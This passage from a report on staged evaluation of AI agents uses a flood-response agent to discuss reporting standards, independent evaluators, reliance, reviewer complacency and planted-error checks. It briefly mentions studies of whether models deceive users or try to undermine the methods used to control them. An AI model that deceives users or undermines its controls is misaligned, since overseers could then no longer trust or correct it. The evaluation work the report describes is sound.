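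DECIDE-AI deliberately leaves out cost. The experts gave the two proposed items on health economics their lowest ratings, and many thought cost belonged in a separate kind of evaluation. Leaving it out makes sense for a small clinical study concerned mainly with safety, but less so for an agent that might run each request several times, because the budget then affects how reliable the agent can be.

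The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on guidance for an earlier stage. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft, AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026. Under the draft, evaluators define what they want to measure and then choose benchmarks that fit. The practices are voluntary, focus on capability, and cover automated tests but not expert panels or live use. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from a network of government AI institutes, doesn't cover agent evaluations or how to interpret results. It refers readers who want to test agents to other sources, including the NIST draft.

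Each standard therefore covers one kind of study, and none covers an agent's progress from one stage to the next. A developer could complete every item in DECIDE-AI and STREAM without revealing that 11 other versions had failed, or that the agent tested in the clinic had different tools from the one tested on the benchmark.

Completing a checklist also doesn't make an evaluation good. Both groups warn that their standards concern the quality of the report, not of the study. A team can satisfy a DECIDE-AI item by stating that it didn't evaluate something and explaining why. That statement is still useful, because a reader who knows that nobody tested the agent on coastal floods can avoid using it for them.

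### Who writes the report

A developer that tests its own agent also decides what to publish. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators some access to their internal work. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six METR staff members have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

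OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six Apollo staff will study whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. A staged programme also needs outside review of its tests, because a badly designed test can pass an unfit agent even if the developer reports the score honestly.

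NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and that OpenAI acted voluntarily.

Redactions do less damage if readers know that something is missing. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so Apollo could disclose, for example, that it had no access to a particular kind of data. If details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Delays can be more serious than redactions, since a report that appears after a model's release can't influence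 the decision to release it.

These evaluators study general models. The emergency service might learn from their reports whether the model inside the flood agent tends to deceive its users, but not whether the agent gives good rescue advice. To test the advice, the service would still need outside testers with a written right to publish unfavourable results.

### Trust and justified reliance

Trust is a belief or feeling about the agent, while reliance is what people do, such as following its advice or skipping a check. A coordinator may distrust the agent and rely on it anyway because she has no time to check its work. Reliance is justified when the evidence shows that the agent's work on a given kind of case is good enough to act on.

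Vasey and colleagues left users' trust out of DECIDE-AI because researchers have no generally accepted way to measure it. Shukla recommends a questionnaire about how credible and reliable people find a system, and also suggests observing when they accept its output, override it or ask for an explanation. Observing people's decisions is more informative about reliance, but the share of advice they accept isn't enough. Suppose three coordinators each receive the same 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad:

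| Coordinator | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Ben | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76% |
| Carla | 61 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 76% |

Ben and Carla accept the same amount of advice, but Ben rejects most of the bad advice, while Carla does no better than chance. The service can tell them apart only if it knows which advice was bad, which usually means testing people on cases with known faults.

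Giving people better information doesn't always improve their decisions. At the clinics in Nairobi, for example, red warnings made little difference until the clinics had also improved the software and coached their staff.

Weber and Taneja cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people became less willing to use a forecasting algorithm after watching it work, even when they saw it outperform a human forecaster. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human after seeing a mistake. Those were simple statistical algorithms, and people may be more forgiving of an agent that explains its advice in fluent prose.

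None of these studies tested whether knowing which stages an agent has passed helps people rely on it more sensibly. The emergency service could test this before live use by giving two groups of coordinators the same 40 pieces of advice, ten of them bad, and telling only one group that the agent had passed four stages. If that group followed more of the good advice and no more of the bad, the information helped. If it followed more of both, the information mainly made people less critical.

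### Reviewers who stop checking

Even a careful reviewer may check less after months of good output. Psychologists call this *automation complacency*. In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found it in experts as well as novices, especially when other tasks competed for their attention. Practice alone didn't prevent it. A flood creates these conditions because the coordinator has to read the agent's maps while answering calls and tracking boats.

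Checking less is partly a reasonable response to a reliable agent. If one map in 200 is faulty and each check takes ten minutes, an analyst spends about 33 hours on checks for every fault she finds. On a busy night she might have better uses for her time, but nobody else will catch the faulty map if she doesn't.

The agent's output can also make proper checking impossible. Angelidis and colleagues point out that people can check only what they can see, so oversight becomes rubber-stamping if the agent leaves out its evidence and uncertainty. An analyst who receives only a finished map can do little except accept it or redo the work. If the map comes with the image, its date and the areas of doubt, she can start with the parts most likely to be wrong.

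Complacency makes a falling correction rate ambiguous. Leaving aside needless corrections:

correction rate = share of outputs with faults × share of those faults that the reviewer catches

Suppose analysts corrected 24% of the flood agent's maps in January and 6% in April. These rates alone don't show why corrections fell. The agent may have improved, so that only 6% of its maps now have faults and the analysts catch them all. Or 24% may still have faults, and the analysts now catch only a quarter of them. April's floods may also have been smaller and easier to map.

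Planted errors, which Weber and Taneja recommend, measure the second part of the formula directly. If analysts catch 15 of 20, their true catch rate is probably between 53% and 89%. A correction rate of 6% would then correspond to a fault rate of about 7% to 11%. Twenty planted maps can show that analysts are missing some faults, but are too few for a precise estimate.

The software must stop a planted map from reaching rescue teams even if the analyst approves it. The planted faults should also be about as hard to spot as real ones, or the catch rate will be misleading. Even then, the test covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. Telling analysts that the service plants errors, though not when, is fairer, but it will probably make them check more carefully, so the measured catch rate may no longer apply if the planting stops.

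### Authority at the last stage

Angelidis and colleagues, like Weber and Taneja, argue that an agent should earn its autonomy through evidence. Staging supports this by linking each permission to a test, so a coordinator can see why the agent may fetch scenes alone but not send boats. However, success in the early stages may lead people to trust the agent in the last stage without evidence that it performs well there.

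The specimen shows how this could happen. It includes 1,250 runs in the tool tests but only eight live floods. A salesperson could truthfully report four serious errors in 1,388 tests, a rate of 0.3%, but 90% of those tests were short tasks with known answers. A record of no serious errors in eight live floods is compatible with a serious-error rate as high as 31%.

The true rate is probably much lower than 31%, because the agent made only one serious error in 30 past floods. How much the earlier results should reassure a coordinator depends on how well they predict live work, and nobody has measured that for this agent. Real research also often has much less live testing than early testing. In the healthcare survey, about 12 studies used benchmarks or simulations for every one that tested an agent in live care.

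Without stages, though, coordinators would probably judge the agent by a leaderboard score or by how well it writes, and both are worse guides. The danger comes mainly from combining the stages into a single verdict, which the service can avoid by reporting the evidence for each job separately. On the specimen's evidence, coordinators could rely on the agent to fetch scenes, with occasional checks. They could use its maps as drafts if an analyst checks the cloud-covered areas. They should treat its rescue advice as a second opinion, and the screen showing it should state that the agent has been tested in only eight live floods and that nobody acted on its advice in them.
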